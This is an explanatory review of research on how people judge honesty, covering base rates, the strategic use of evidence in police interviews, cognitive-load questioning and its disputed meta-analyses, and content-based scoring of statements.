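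Street, Bischof and colleagues told 80 people about imaginary players who had all denied cheating at a trivia game. Because the players were imaginary, the experimenters could decide how much each behavior revealed about honesty. Participants learned over many trials how often players with, say, a higher-pitched voice had told the truth. They then heard either that the game was easy and most players had been honest, or that it was so hard that most had cheated. When a behavior gave no information about honesty, participants called 67% of players honest if they had heard the game was easy and 41% if they had heard it was hard. What they had heard about the game made less difference when the behavior was more informative.

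Participants who thought the game was hard estimated on average that 58.5% of players had cheated, and they called about the same share liars. Their guesses were sensible but not ideal, because with no other information they would have been right more often if they had called every player a liar.

Levine says he has never seen a lie bias in his own data, but this experiment produced one. The result doesn't clearly refute him, because the experimenters told people that most players cheated, and he counts that kind of warning as a trigger for suspicion. They also asked for a verdict on every player. Their results therefore show how people decide once the question of honesty has come up, whereas Levine mainly claims that it seldom does.

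The two theories also disagree about how many judges become more accurate as the share of lies rises. Street predicts this for judges who expect lies, and the Park-Levine model allows it for anyone who is more accurate on lies than on truths. For example, a judge who calls 41% of players honest whatever they say will correctly judge 41% of the honest ones and 59% of the cheats. Expectations seem to matter, since the investigators in Kassin's study lost their bias toward guilt when they learned that half the confessions were false.

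Experiments in which judges could answer "unsure" support Street's account. With that option, truth bias shrank or disappeared, as it should if many "true" verdicts are guesses. A 2013 experiment by Charles Bond and colleagues is harder for him to explain. Sánchez and colleagues report that judges were 97% accurate when they knew only whether the speaker had an incentive to lie, but 76% accurate when they could also see the speaker. The speaker's demeanor, a poor clue, distracted them from the incentive, an almost perfect one. Street replies that his theory doesn't cover how people combine several clues about the same statement. That makes the result compatible with his theory, but the theory then leaves out a situation that people face all the time. Levine and Street have since jointly compared their rival theories in *Lie–truth judgments* (2024).

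The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much more vigilant than a default presumption of honesty would suggest. He was part of the group around Dan Sperber that introduced the idea of "epistemic vigilance" in 2010. In Mercier's view, people routinely compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. His argument is partly evolutionary. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Mercier would therefore expect people to resist an implausible or self-serving claim even if nobody has mentioned lying.

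In Mercier's view, people stay vigilant by considering how plausible a claim is and what motives the speaker has, rather than by constantly watching for signs of insincerity. Graham attributes the idea of constant watching to the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, and the low accuracy of judgments from demeanor counts heavily against it. Clare's experiment is a better test of Mercier's view, because some of the statements were implausible and participants still hardly ever mentioned deception. A defender could say that people can be vigilant without being aware of it, or can reject a claim as mistaken without thinking of it as a lie. To settle the matter, researchers would have to observe whether people act on implausible claims when nobody has asked them to judge honesty.

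Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands, including 958 who had encountered a fraud attempt without falling for it. Of these 958, 69% said they had recognized the fraud because they knew about such schemes, while only 7.8% had looked for more information. People who relied on such knowledge were also less likely to become victims. The result fits all three theories. Levine could call a familiar scam a trigger, Street could call it knowledge of the situation, and Mercier could say that people check messages against what they know. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people believe whatever they are told, and it suggests that learning about particular frauds is more useful than general wariness.

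### Why the presumption is useful

Levine argues that people couldn't communicate or cooperate efficiently if they had to check everything they heard. Other theorists assume that because humans evolved to deceive each other, they must also have evolved to detect deception. Levine thinks deterring lies takes less effort than detecting them. Parents teach children not to lie, and religions and legal systems punish lying, so people can usually trust one another without much risk. This is a plausible explanation of how the presumption of honesty arose, but experiments on students can't show that it is true.

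The case for presuming honesty today is stronger because it follows from arithmetic. When one message in ten is a lie, someone who believes everything is right 90% of the time, while Bond and DePaulo's average judge is right 60% of the time. Judging each message individually gives more correct answers than believing everything only if more than about 45% of the messages are lies.

Whether it is worth trying to spot lies depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If one message in ten is a lie, the average judge catches 47 lies per thousand messages but wrongly doubts 351 truths. The effort is then worthwhile only if missing a lie is about seven and a half times as harmful as doubting an honest person. That may well be true when someone asks for a large loan, but it rarely is when a colleague explains why he was late. If only one message in a hundred is a lie, missing a lie would have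 to be about 82 times as harmful.

These figures apply only when a listener has nothing better to go on than demeanor and a short statement. Someone who can check a document should be much readier to do so. The figures also don't account for the fact that a few people tell a large share of lies. An employer who presumes that all his staff are honest will be right about nearly everything most of them say, but he will also trust an embezzler, who depends on that trust and may keep it for years.

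## Questioning that holds back the evidence

Many police interrogations begin with the officer presenting the evidence, and some police manuals recommend this, according to *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005). A guilty suspect then knows what his story has to explain. If the officer tells him that a witness saw him in a bookshop, he will admit he was there but say he was looking for a birthday present. An innocent customer might give the same answer, so the officer has only demeanor to tell them apart.

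Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg developed a method called strategic use of evidence. The interviewer withholds the evidence until the suspect has given an account that it can confirm or contradict.

### Why guilty suspects hold back and innocent ones don't

Guilty and innocent suspects both want the interviewer to believe them, but only the guilty have a crime to hide, and they don't know how much the interviewer knows. If she asks an open question, a guilty suspect can leave out anything incriminating. If she asks directly whether he was in the shop, he must either admit it, which looks bad, or deny it and hope that nobody can prove otherwise. Guilty suspects in Hartwig's experiments tended to choose denial. Hartwig compares leaving things out to avoiding a threat and denial to escaping one, as in research on conditioning, though she says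 she came to this interpretation only after seeing the results.

Innocent suspects usually tell the whole story, including the parts that look bad for them. Hartwig asked 82 mock suspects how they had tried to seem truthful. About 60% of the liars had a strategy going into the interview, compared with 38% of the truth tellers, who mostly reported just telling what happened. About 83% of the truth tellers expected the interviewer to believe them, and many said, in effect, that their innocence showed. Hartwig suggests that people overestimate how visible their inner states are and believe that the world treats good people fairly.

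That confidence is risky when the interviewer judges by demeanor. In research by Kassin and Norwick, innocent suspects were more likely than guilty ones to waive their right to silence, according to *Scientific Interrogation* (Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues, 2025), a review whose contributors include Hartwig and Granhag. Talking freely helps an innocent person much more if the interviewer has facts to compare with the story.

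The method also depends on what the suspect thinks the interviewer knows. Suspects tend to reveal more when they believe the evidence is strong, so a liar who underestimates it is the easiest to catch. One who overestimates it may admit everything the interviewer could know, and then nothing he says will contradict the evidence.

### The procedure

Suppose someone stole a wallet from a briefcase in a bookshop, and the police found a customer's fingerprints on the briefcase. The prints show that the customer touched it, but not that he opened it or took anything. The method is meant for evidence like this, which suggests guilt without proving it. If a camera had filmed him taking the wallet, the police wouldn't need an interview to learn whether he was lying.

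Before the interview, the interviewer lists the evidence and every innocent explanation for it she can think of. The customer may have moved the briefcase to reach a shelf, mistaken it for his own, or handled it on another day because he knows the owner. She prepares a question to test each explanation. If she misses an explanation, a liar can use it later without contradicting anything he has said.

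She begins by asking him to describe his afternoon in as much detail as he can, and she doesn't interrupt. Then she asks narrower questions, such as which shops he visited, whether he noticed any bags, and whether he picked up or moved anything that wasn't his. She also asks whether he owns a briefcase or has handled one recently. She doesn't mention fingerprints, but several questions in a row about briefcases would give him a strong hint, so it makes sense to mix them with questions about the rest of his afternoon.

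The interviewer reveals the evidence only then, moving from vague to specific. She can plan this step with the Evidence Framing Matrix, a grid that sorts descriptions of a piece of evidence by their precision and the strength of the source they name. In an example from *Verbal Lie Detection* (2022), the interviewer first tells a suspect only that she has information about a recent visit to the central station. By the end, she tells him that camera footage shows him collecting a package from a deposit box there, and gives the date and time. At each step she asks him for an explanation without accusing him.

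In the bookshop case, the interview might go like this.

| Stage | A liar's likely answer | An innocent customer's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free account of the afternoon | Says he walked around town and went home | Mentions the bookshop, and perhaps the briefcase |
| Question about which shops he visited | Names a bakery | Names the bakery and the bookshop |
| Question about touching other people's things | Says he touched nothing | Says he moved a briefcase to reach the bottom shelf |
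| Vague disclosure: the police have information that he was in the bookshop | Remembers looking in for a minute | Confirms what he has already said |
| Specific disclosure: his fingerprints are on the briefcase | Says he must have pushed it out of the way | Says it must be the one he moved |

Both men end up saying that they moved the briefcase, but the innocent customer says so before he knows about the fingerprints, while the liar first claims that he touched nothing and changes his story only after he learns of them. Researchers call the clash between his denial and the fingerprints a statement-evidence inconsistency, and his change of story a within-statement inconsistency. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* describes a similar change by a robber who, when he begins to suspect that cameras filmed him, admits that he was in the shopping mall but not that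 he was in the shop. If the interviewer had begun with the fingerprints, both customers could have said at once that they moved the briefcase.

Real suspects are less predictable than the two in the table. In an invented example, 60% of guilty suspects and 10% of innocent ones contradict the evidence. If half of all suspects are guilty, 86% of those who contradict the evidence are guilty. If only one suspect in ten is guilty, the figure falls to 40%, which is too low to convict anyone but well above the 12% for accusations based on demeanor at the same base rate.

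### Experiments with police trainees

Hartwig first tested whether police officers do better when they can ask their own questions. Thirty criminal investigators, with an average of almost 22 years in the police, each interrogated one mock suspect in their own way and watched a recording of a colleague interrogating another. They were right 56.7% of the time in both roles, which is not significantly better than chance, so choosing their own questions evidently didn't help them.

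In her next experiment, some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while others ran a harmless errand there that involved touching the same briefcase. The witness reports and fingerprints fit both groups, so they couldn't by themselves show who was guilty. Other students then watched interviews with both groups. They were right 42.9% of the time if the interviewer had revealed the evidence at the start, and 61.7% if she had waited until the end. Late disclosure mainly helped them recognize lies. With it, they caught about two thirds of the liars but believed only slightly more than half of the truth tellers. Hartwig suspects that they took contradictions of the evidence as a sign of lying but didn't take agreement with it as a sign of honesty.

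In the best-known test, which Hartwig and colleagues published in 2006, 82 police trainees each received a short case file and interviewed a different mock suspect. Half of the trainees had also taken a course of about three hours, in which they learned to find the incriminating facts in a case file, plan questions about them, and hold the evidence back, and then practiced on one another. The other half interviewed however they liked. Among the trained interviewers, 85.4% correctly judged whether their suspect was lying, compared with 56.1% of the untrained ones.

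Hartwig's percentages for liars and truth tellers imply these numbers of suspects.

| | Liars judged correctly | Truth tellers judged correctly | All suspects judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained interviewers | 18 of 21 | 17 of 20 | 35 of 41 |
| Untrained interviewers | 11 of 20 | 12 of 21 | 23 of 41 |

The trained group judged both liars and truth tellers accurately, so the course did more than make them suspicious. But the group gave only 41 verdicts, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is wide, from about 72% to 93%. Hartwig didn't retest the trainees, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

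A later American study found lower accuracy. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues report that law enforcement officers trained in the method by Luke and colleagues (2016) were right 65% of the time, against 43% for untrained officers. They suggest that experienced officers already have their own ways of interviewing and are harder to teach than novices. The gain of 22 percentage points was not far below the 29 points in the Swedish experiment, and both estimates are imprecise. Training clearly helped in both countries, but an average police force shouldn't expect 85% accuracy.

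### Where the improvement comes from

The Swedish course, which taught nothing about how liars look or sound, led liars to contradict the evidence more often with trained interviewers than with untrained ones. Truth tellers' accounts agreed with the evidence equally well in both groups. The more a suspect contradicted the evidence, the more likely a trained interviewer was to judge him a liar, but untrained interviewers' verdicts were not significantly linked to these contradictions.

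The trained interviewers created the kind of strong cue that Hartwig and Bond found most lies lack, and then used it. The experiment gives no evidence that the interviewers became more perceptive, and they would probably have had no advantage in judging a stranger they knew nothing about. Any careful person with the case file and a transcript could find the same contradictions.

A contradiction is also more useful than an impression because a prosecutor can show the court a recorded denial alongside a fingerprint report that conflicts with it, whereas a detective can't prove that a suspect seemed shifty. Police Chief Magazine's *A Paradigm Shift in Science-Based Interviewing* advises investigators to seek accounts that the evidence can test, so that it can disprove a guilty suspect's claims of innocence and support an innocent suspect's truthful account.

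### Late or gradual disclosure

In *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021) updated a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and colleagues. They found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more than innocent ones do, and that guilty suspects do so more when the interviewer reveals it late or gradually rather than early. But their analysis of gradual disclosure included only guilty suspects, so it doesn't show how gradual disclosure affects innocent people.

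*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) lists effect sizes of 1.06 from the 2014 meta-analysis and 1.72 from the later one. Even the smaller figure is more than three times that of the strongest well-studied cues in DePaulo's meta-analysis. But these effect sizes describe how often suspects contradict the evidence, not interviewers' accuracy. They may also be too high. Oleszkiewicz and Watson found signs that smaller studies report larger differences, as happens when disappointing results go unpublished, and they urge considerable caution about the size of some effects.

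The basic finding has held up since then. Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, asked 101 people to play a thief and convince an interviewer over video that they were innocent. Late disclosure led them to contradict the evidence and change their stories more often. The strength of the evidence had no clear effect, but the attempts to make it seem weak or strong didn't reliably work. Every participant played a guilty suspect, so the experiment can't show how many innocent people would have contradicted the evidence.

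*Improving Professional Observers' Veracity Judgements by Tactical Interviewing* (Sandham, Dando and colleagues, 2020) poses the most serious challenge to late disclosure. In the study, 151 people played a computer game as either builders of an Olympic stadium or terrorists posing as builders. An experienced police interviewer, who had about 12 pieces of evidence on each player, then questioned them. He revealed all the evidence at the start, all at the end, or one piece at a time, asking for an explanation of each before moving on. Thirty British police officers with no training in these methods watched recordings of the interviews. They correctly judged whether players were lying 48% of the time after early disclosure, 51% after late disclosure and 68% after piece-by-piece disclosure.

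Sandham and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Dando and Bull (2011), in which trained police interviewers recognized 54% of liars and 42% of truth tellers with late disclosure, compared with 67% and 74% with piece-by-piece disclosure. In another experiment, laypeople who watched recorded interviews showed a similar pattern. The three experiments come from overlapping research teams, so they provide less independent support. Sandham and colleagues also say that each officer saw two liars and two truth tellers per method, but they score officers out of five on each, so their exact percentages may be unreliable.

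Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the 85% in Sweden. The amount of evidence may explain part of the difference. An interviewer can keep a couple of facts in mind until the end, but with a dozen, the interviewer has to remember each one and everything the suspect has said about it. Sandham and colleagues add that an innocent person who hears all the evidence at the end may struggle to respond to it. Piece-by-piece disclosure lets him clear up each point as it arises and lets observers see how well his answers fit the evidence. It is probably the better choice when the case file is large.

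However, in a mock-terrorism experiment with 86 students, gradual disclosure seemed to make innocent suspects behave more like guilty ones. Contradictions were a clearer sign of guilt when the interviewer waited until the end to disclose the evidence. Researchers use "gradual" both for revealing several pieces of evidence one by one and for describing a single piece in increasingly specific terms, and findings about one approach may not apply to the other.

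The officers in Sandham and colleagues' study were most confident after early disclosure of the evidence, when they did no better than guessing. Sandham and colleagues suspect that the officers trusted this kind of interview because it was familiar. If so, officers may be reluctant to give up early disclosure even though it works badly.

Some interviewers reveal evidence to get new information rather than to test honesty. In the Shift-of-Strategy approach, the interviewer asks what happened before and after the crime, and only then about the crime itself. Whenever the suspect contradicts the evidence, she tells him so. He may then think that she knows more than she does, and that talking will make him look more innocent. Lina Nyström further developed and tested the approach in her doctoral research, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Strategic presentation of evidence makes criminal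 suspects reveal more information*. Seeking new information this way can conflict with detecting lies, because a suspect who learns early what the interviewer knows can avoid further contradictions.

### Limits of the method

Strategic use of evidence requires facts that the interviewer learned from someone other than the suspect. Brennen and Magnussen consider it by far the most promising method that relies on human judges, but only for investigations of a few people at a time. It would be useless for screening airport passengers, because officers usually know nothing about them in advance.

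The evidence also has to be correct. If a witness mistakes an innocent man for the customer, the man will seem to be lying when he truthfully says he never entered the bookshop. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* (2021) examines how interviewers who don't know that a witness's statement contains errors respond when a suspect disputes it. It also cites research linking fabricated evidence to false confessions. Interviewers should therefore recheck the evidence before concluding that a suspect who contradicts it has lied.

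Innocent people also contradict correct evidence. Some forget what they did, and few people would remember a week later that they had briefly moved a briefcase. Others conceal something unrelated to the crime, such as an affair or a day off work taken under false pretenses. Brennen and Magnussen therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues advise interviewers to let suspects explain, since normal memory errors can produce the same inconsistencies as lies. In most of the experiments, suspects described something they had just done, so the researchers probably saw fewer honest mistakes than a detective would.

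Liars can adapt if they learn or guess what the police know. The thief in the example could say from the start that he moved the briefcase, and the fingerprints would then support his story. A suspect might expect this kind of evidence because an accomplice has already been questioned, or because he has been interviewed before or has read about the method. Sandham and colleagues note that British police also have to disclose some information before an interview, which gives guilty suspects time to prepare a story. *Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* tries to resolve a dispute between psychologists and lawyers about how much the police should hold back. Withholding evidence makes lies easier to expose, but a lawyer can't advise a client properly without knowing the case against him.

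Nearly all of this research uses mock crimes, often with students as suspects. The suspects face no prison sentence, have seldom dealt with the police, and have little time to prepare. Hartwig acknowledges that real suspects differ psychologically from the general population and that her cases involved few pieces of evidence. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues, who include a retired Los Angeles police officer, say they have used the method successfully, even with a single piece of evidence. Their experience suggests the method is practical but doesn't show how often they would have reached the right answer without it.

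Holding back evidence can also help test factual claims outside police work. If a job applicant says she managed ten people, but the employer has a staff list from her old job that names only four, he could ask her to describe the team before he mentions the list. If she describes four employees and six contractors without prompting, her claim becomes more credible. Her stated wish to build a career at the firm is harder to test. If the employer happens to know that she has accepted a place on a course abroad next year, he can ask about her plans before mentioning it. Usually he will have no such evidence to hold back, so the method can't help him judge whether she means it.

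## Questioning that makes lying harder

Strategic use of evidence requires the interviewer to have evidence. Aldert Vrij and his colleagues at the University of Portsmouth have tried to find questions that work without it and are harder for liars than for honest people. Their method, which they call the cognitive approach, assumes that lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth. An interviewer can exploit this by making the interview more mentally demanding, asking something the liar hasn't prepared for, or getting people to say more than a liar would like to.

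### When lying takes more effort

In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues give several reasons why lying should be hard work. A liar has to invent a story that fits whatever the interviewer knows or might find out, and then remember it. Liars are also less confident than honest people that the interviewer will believe them, so they monitor their own manner and the interviewer's reactions. At the same time, they have to hold back the truth, which tends to come to mind automatically, and produce the lie deliberately.

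Response times support the premise. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying* (2018) pooled 21 studies with 792 participants and found that people answered much faster when telling the truth than when lying (d = 1.45). This difference is far larger than any in DePaulo's list of cues, but it comes from laboratory tasks that time answers to simple questions. An interviewer listening to someone describe an afternoon has no comparably clean measure.

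Many lies also take little effort. A liar who has rehearsed has already made up the story, and Sharon Leal, a psychologist at Portsmouth, says in Day (2026), *Watching body language won't catch a liar. Asking these questions will*, that people telling high-stakes lies have normally practised them. Leal considers remembering the rehearsed version a burden in itself. It may be, but it is probably a lighter one than making up a story on the spot. Other lies are mostly true. A suspect who says he spent the evening at a friend's house, but leaves out the 20 minutes when he slipped away to the scene of the crime, has almost nothing to invent.

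Telling the truth about one's intentions can also be hard, because it requires imagining events that haven't happened, whereas a liar can describe a memory instead. In an experiment on intentions, one liar who had to hide a plan to steal from a library described the walk through the library that she took every week on her way to basketball practice.

In *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, Neequaye examines seven justifications for the idea that extra mental load exposes lies, including the claim that liars must suppress the truth. He finds them too vague for anyone to judge how close the idea is to the truth. An interviewer who doesn't know which part of lying is hard, and for whom, can't predict whether a question will trouble a liar more than an honest person.

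### Telling the story backward

The obvious way to add mental load is to have people tell their story in reverse order. This conflicts with the order in which they stored the events in memory, and it stops them from filling in the account from a general idea of how such events usually unfold. In an experiment published in 2008, Vrij and colleagues asked half of the liars and half of the truth tellers to do this. Observers who watched the recordings caught 60% of the lies told in reverse order and 42% of the other lies.

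Vrij and colleagues' review reports no matching figure for truths, so observers may have caught more lies simply because they became more suspicious. Without the technique, observers caught only 42% of lies, compared with 47% for Bond and DePaulo's judges, so some of the 18-point gain may come from an unusually low baseline.

*A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* (2015) includes figures for both truths and lies. Psychologists in California asked students to plan either to look for reference materials in a library or to steal them, then intercepted the students on the way. The would-be thieves used a cover story. Some students described their plans in order and others in reverse, and 145 online observers judged the recordings.

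| | Described in order | Described in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Truths judged correctly | 47% | 37% |
| Lies judged correctly | 36% | 40% |

Reverse order made observers more likely to say "lie" but no better at telling liars from truth tellers. They also thought the truth tellers were thinking harder than the liars, especially in reverse order. A serious weakness of the experiment is that it used only 19 interviews. The fall from 47% to 37% comes from comparing five honest students with four others, so a single awkward speaker could account for much of it.

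Better evidence comes from *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit* (Brimbal, Jones and Quinby, 2025), a preregistered replication of two Portsmouth experiments from 2012. Participants carried out a mission, then lied in one interview and told the truth in another, telling the story both forward and backward each time. They gave more detail and sounded more plausible when telling the truth, but telling the story backward didn't widen the gap. When other people read transcripts or watched videos of the interviews, reverse order made no difference to their overall accuracy.

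Vrij and Leal (2023) replied that they fully agreed about the technique, having reached the same conclusion in 2016, but they raised two objections to the replication. The judges worked online and may not have paid attention, and the interviewees were less motivated than those in 2012. Inattentive judges can't explain why the researchers who coded the interviews also found no benefit. The objection about motivation is more plausible, because telling a story backward is tiring, and an honest person who doesn't make the effort to give a full account will sound more like a liar.

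Vrij and Leal don't recommend their other ways of adding load either, such as making people hold eye contact or remember a car's number plate while they talk. The differences between liars and truth tellers were weak, and they doubt that interviewers could give such instructions in real life. They think they came closest to success by interviewing suspects in pairs and interrupting them so that each had to continue the other's story. Lying pairs waited longer before continuing and more often repeated the partner's last words. Observers who knew to watch for these signs, and for how smoothly the story continued, were right 76.7% of the time.

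Load may fail because it slows honest people down. In the response-time studies, adding load shrank the difference between lies and truths from d = 1.45 to 1.28, mainly because truths took longer. Brennan and Hutchison (2026), in *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load*, found no link between load and either liars' response times or their success in avoiding detection. Popular advice has been slow to reflect such findings, and as late as July 2026 Day still described telling a story backward as easy for honest people and hard for liars.

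### Questions the liar has not prepared for

Unexpected questions take away the benefit of rehearsal but put little extra strain on honest people, who can answer from memory. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in an earlier paper also titled *Outsmarting the Liars*, tested this with pairs of people who either had eaten lunch together at a restaurant or were pretending they had. All had time to prepare. The interviewer saw each person alone and began with expected questions, such as what they had done in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked where the nearest other diners sat and who finished eating first, and asked each person to draw the layout of the room.

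The researchers measured how well the two partners' answers agreed. On the expected questions, agreement didn't separate lying pairs from honest ones better than chance. On the unexpected questions, they could use it to classify up to 80% of pairs correctly, and the drawings worked best.

Drawing also helps with a single suspect, because a sketch commits the suspect to a position for every object, while a spoken description can leave positions vague. In a second experiment, 31 mock agents each collected a decoder from another agent, then 15 told the truth about where this had happened and 16 lied. When asked to describe the place, 8 truth tellers and 2 liars mentioned the other agent. When asked to draw it, 12 truth tellers and 2 liars included the agent. Classifying those who drew the agent as truthful and the rest as lying would have been correct for 26 of the 31 (84%), compared with 22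 (71%) using mentions of the agent in the descriptions.

Which questions are unexpected depends on the lie. *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012) assumes that people lying about a coming trip will expect factual questions about it, but not questions about how they planned it, how they will get there or what its most important event will involve. Consistent with this, participants in a later experiment found questions about planning more surprising than questions about what they intended, and truth tellers gave more detail than liars about the planning but not about the intentions. The planning has already happened, so an honest person can remember it rather than imagine it.

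An employer could use the same idea with an applicant who says she wants to build her career at the firm, by asking how she chose it and what else she considered. But she could have planned carefully without meaning to stay. The devil's-advocate technique tests more directly what she thinks. The interviewer asks people to argue for the view they profess and then to give arguments against it. Most people have thought more about the reasons for their opinions than the reasons against, so honest people should have more to say in the first answer. Liars invent arguments in the first answer and give their real ones in the second. In an experiment on issues that participants felt strongly about, such as the war in Afghanistan, the difference in length between the two answers correctly identified 75% of truth tellers and 78% of liars.

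This is one of the few results in the field about professed attitudes, but applying it to loyalty would be risky. An employee who is sincerely attached to her firm and has also thought hard about its faults might give a long answer to the second question, and the method would wrongly classify her as insincere.

Vrij and colleagues argue that liars can't defeat unexpected questions because, by definition, they haven't prepared for them. But liars can learn which questions to expect. Two accomplices who have read about the restaurant experiment can most easily prepare by visiting the restaurant and agreeing on a floor plan.

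### Getting people to say more

Honest people often leave out a great deal because they don't know how much detail the interviewer wants. Liars have reason to keep a story short, since they must remember every detail they add and the interviewer might check it. If an interviewer can get both to talk more, honest people should add more detail than liars.

One tool for this is the model statement, usually a recording of someone describing an unrelated event in great detail. According to Vrij (2022), it draws out more information than telling people to give details, because it changes their idea of how much detail is enough.

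*You cannot hide your telephone lies* reports two studies on insurance claims. In the first, telephone operators at a fraud detection company interviewed 40 mock claimants, 21 of whom were lying, and judged exactly half of them correctly. The claimants said little, and the honest claims were no more plausible than the false ones. In the second, 43 people heard a recorded account of a day at the motor races before they made their claims, and 40 did not. Those who had heard it gave longer statements, and truth tellers sounded more plausible than liars only in that group.

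The second study measured how plausible the statements were, so we can't tell from it how many more claims an operator would judge correctly. Later results are mixed. The example raises liars' expectations as well as honest people's, and in one later experiment both groups added about the same amount of information. Porter and colleagues conclude from a critical analysis of this research that the model statement isn't ready for practical use.

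Vrij and Leal now include reverse-order recall among these methods. After people have told their story a few times, the interviewer asks them to tell it again from the end, hoping that a new angle will help them remember things they had forgotten. The instruction is the same as in 2008, but the theory is now that it helps honest people remember. Vrij and Leal report that truth tellers add more new information than liars when they retell the story.

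### The disputed 71%

*A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) pooled studies of all three techniques, including 14 that compared the approach directly with a standard interview.

| | Cognitive approach | Standard interview |
|---|---|---|
| Truths classified correctly | 67% | 57% |
| Lies classified correctly | 67% | 47% |
| All statements | 71% | 56% |

The totals are higher than the averages of the rows above them, presumably because some studies reported only a total. Either way, the approach gains about 15 points, which would be a large improvement compared with the roughly three points that training in demeanor adds.

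*A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* (Levine, Blair and Carpenter, 2018) reanalyzed the same data and found a much smaller advantage. Levine and colleagues objected that Vrij, Fisher and Blank had combined studies in which people judged interviews they watched or read with studies in which a statistical formula sorted statements that researchers had measured. They also found that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, and that the most favorable results came from the least reliable data.

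The 56% accuracy for standard interviews is a poor result for formulas, although it is slightly better than people usually do. The formulas that Hartwig and Bond pooled averaged the equivalent of about 73% correct before correction, and the studies were not selected for any special way of asking questions. If formulas typically reach 73% on the statements they were fitted to, then the 71% for a mixture of formulas and people is hard to interpret, and so is the 56% it is supposed to beat.

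Mixing kinds of classification doesn't by itself create a false gain, provided each study used the same kind for both interviews. But it makes the 71% useless for predicting how accurate a detective or an employer would be, since they will make the judgment themselves.

### Why a formula can look better than a judge

A researcher who fits a formula for detecting lies already knows who lied. Suppose she has interviewed 20 liars and 20 truth tellers and measured something unrelated to lying, such as how many times each person said "the". She then picks the cutoff that best separates the groups, in whichever direction works. By chance alone, the best cutoff will on average classify about 63% of the 40 people correctly. If she tries five unrelated measures and keeps the best, the average rises to about 68%. On 40 new people, any of these rules would be right half the time.

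Formulas from real studies inflate accuracy less than the invented ones, because researchers usually measure differences they have reason to expect, and many predict the direction in advance. The rule about drawing the agent has a good theory behind it, but its 84% accuracy comes from 31 people whose answers were already known. Researchers would have to apply the rule to new drawings to learn how well it works.

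The formula also applies the same cutoff to everyone, and its verdicts aren't affected by reluctance to call someone a liar. The restaurant result depended on comparing two partners' drawings and on knowing from the other pairs how much agreement to expect. An interviewer with one suspect and one sketch has no such standard and might well find the sketch convincing.

The formulas can still show that an interview has brought out a difference between liars and truth-tellers that wasn't there before, which matters when the main obstacle is weak cues. Only human verdicts can show whether people can see that difference and use it.

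### What human judges gain

*Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) pooled the studies in which people judged whether someone was lying.

| Human observers | Correct verdicts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.0% | 56.4% to 63.5% |
| All, corrected for bias | 55.0% | 48.8% to 61.2% |
| Not told which cues to look for | 52.4% | 48.8% to 55.9% |
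| Told which cues to look for | 75.8% | 71.5% to 79.9% |

The gain does not extend to observers who simply watch a cleverly conducted interview. They do no better than Bond and DePaulo's judges, who watched ordinary interviews. An officer who adopts the questions but still judges by general impression should therefore expect no improvement in accuracy.

Observers who know what to look for do far better, and nearly all the remaining case for the approach depends on them. Bogaard and colleagues found that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were no better at catching lies, but they were judging answers to ordinary open questions, in which the cues may have been weak. The best explanation of both results is that knowing the right cue helps only if the questioning has made it stronger.

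Even so, the 76% is probably too high. Mac Giolla and Luke found signs of publication bias and large differences between studies. The corrected figure in the table covers all observers, so nobody knows how far the informed group's score would fall. Hindsight may also have helped some of the informed observers. In the study of interrupted pairs, the researchers told them to watch for signs that had distinguished liars from truth tellers in that same research. A detective couldn't be sure that the same signs would apply to a new pair of suspects.

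Even if these judges were right about 76% of truths and 76% of lies, only about 26% of their accusations of lying would be correct when one statement in ten is a lie. That is roughly twice the figure for judgments from demeanor.

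## Judging what is said instead of how it is said

Some of the better cues to lying concern what people say, and a reader can look for them in a transcript without questioning anyone. Psychologists have developed several ways of scoring a statement's content. The most common one is used particularly in cases of child sexual abuse, where the court's only evidence is often the statements of the child and the accused.

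### What coders count

In criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), a trained coder searches an interview transcript for 19 features of true accounts, including plentiful detail, unexpected complications, admitted gaps in memory, and things the speaker describes accurately without having understood them. The method rests on the German psychologist Udo Undeutsch's hypothesis that accounts of real experiences are richer than invented ones. *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements* (Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues, 2016) describes two possible reasons for this difference. Lying usually takes extra mental effort, and liars worry more about the impression they make and may leave out anything they think looks bad, such as a gap in memory.

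Each feature counts in the speaker's favor, but a missing feature doesn't count against her, because the event may have been too simple to describe at length or she may not want to talk about it.

Reality monitoring began as a theory of how people distinguish their own memories of real events from things they have imagined. According to the theory, memories of real events should contain more sights, sounds, feelings, times and places, while memories of imagined events should contain more traces of thinking and reasoning. Coders therefore count both kinds of detail in a statement and treat the traces of thinking as a sign of lying. Researchers use different lists of criteria, some with eight and some with four.

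The psychologist Galit Nahari's verifiability approach counts details that someone could check, such as a card payment, a place with cameras or a meeting with a named person. Liars know that detail makes a story believable, but also that an investigator may check it. Nahari and her colleagues therefore expected liars to give details that nobody can check.

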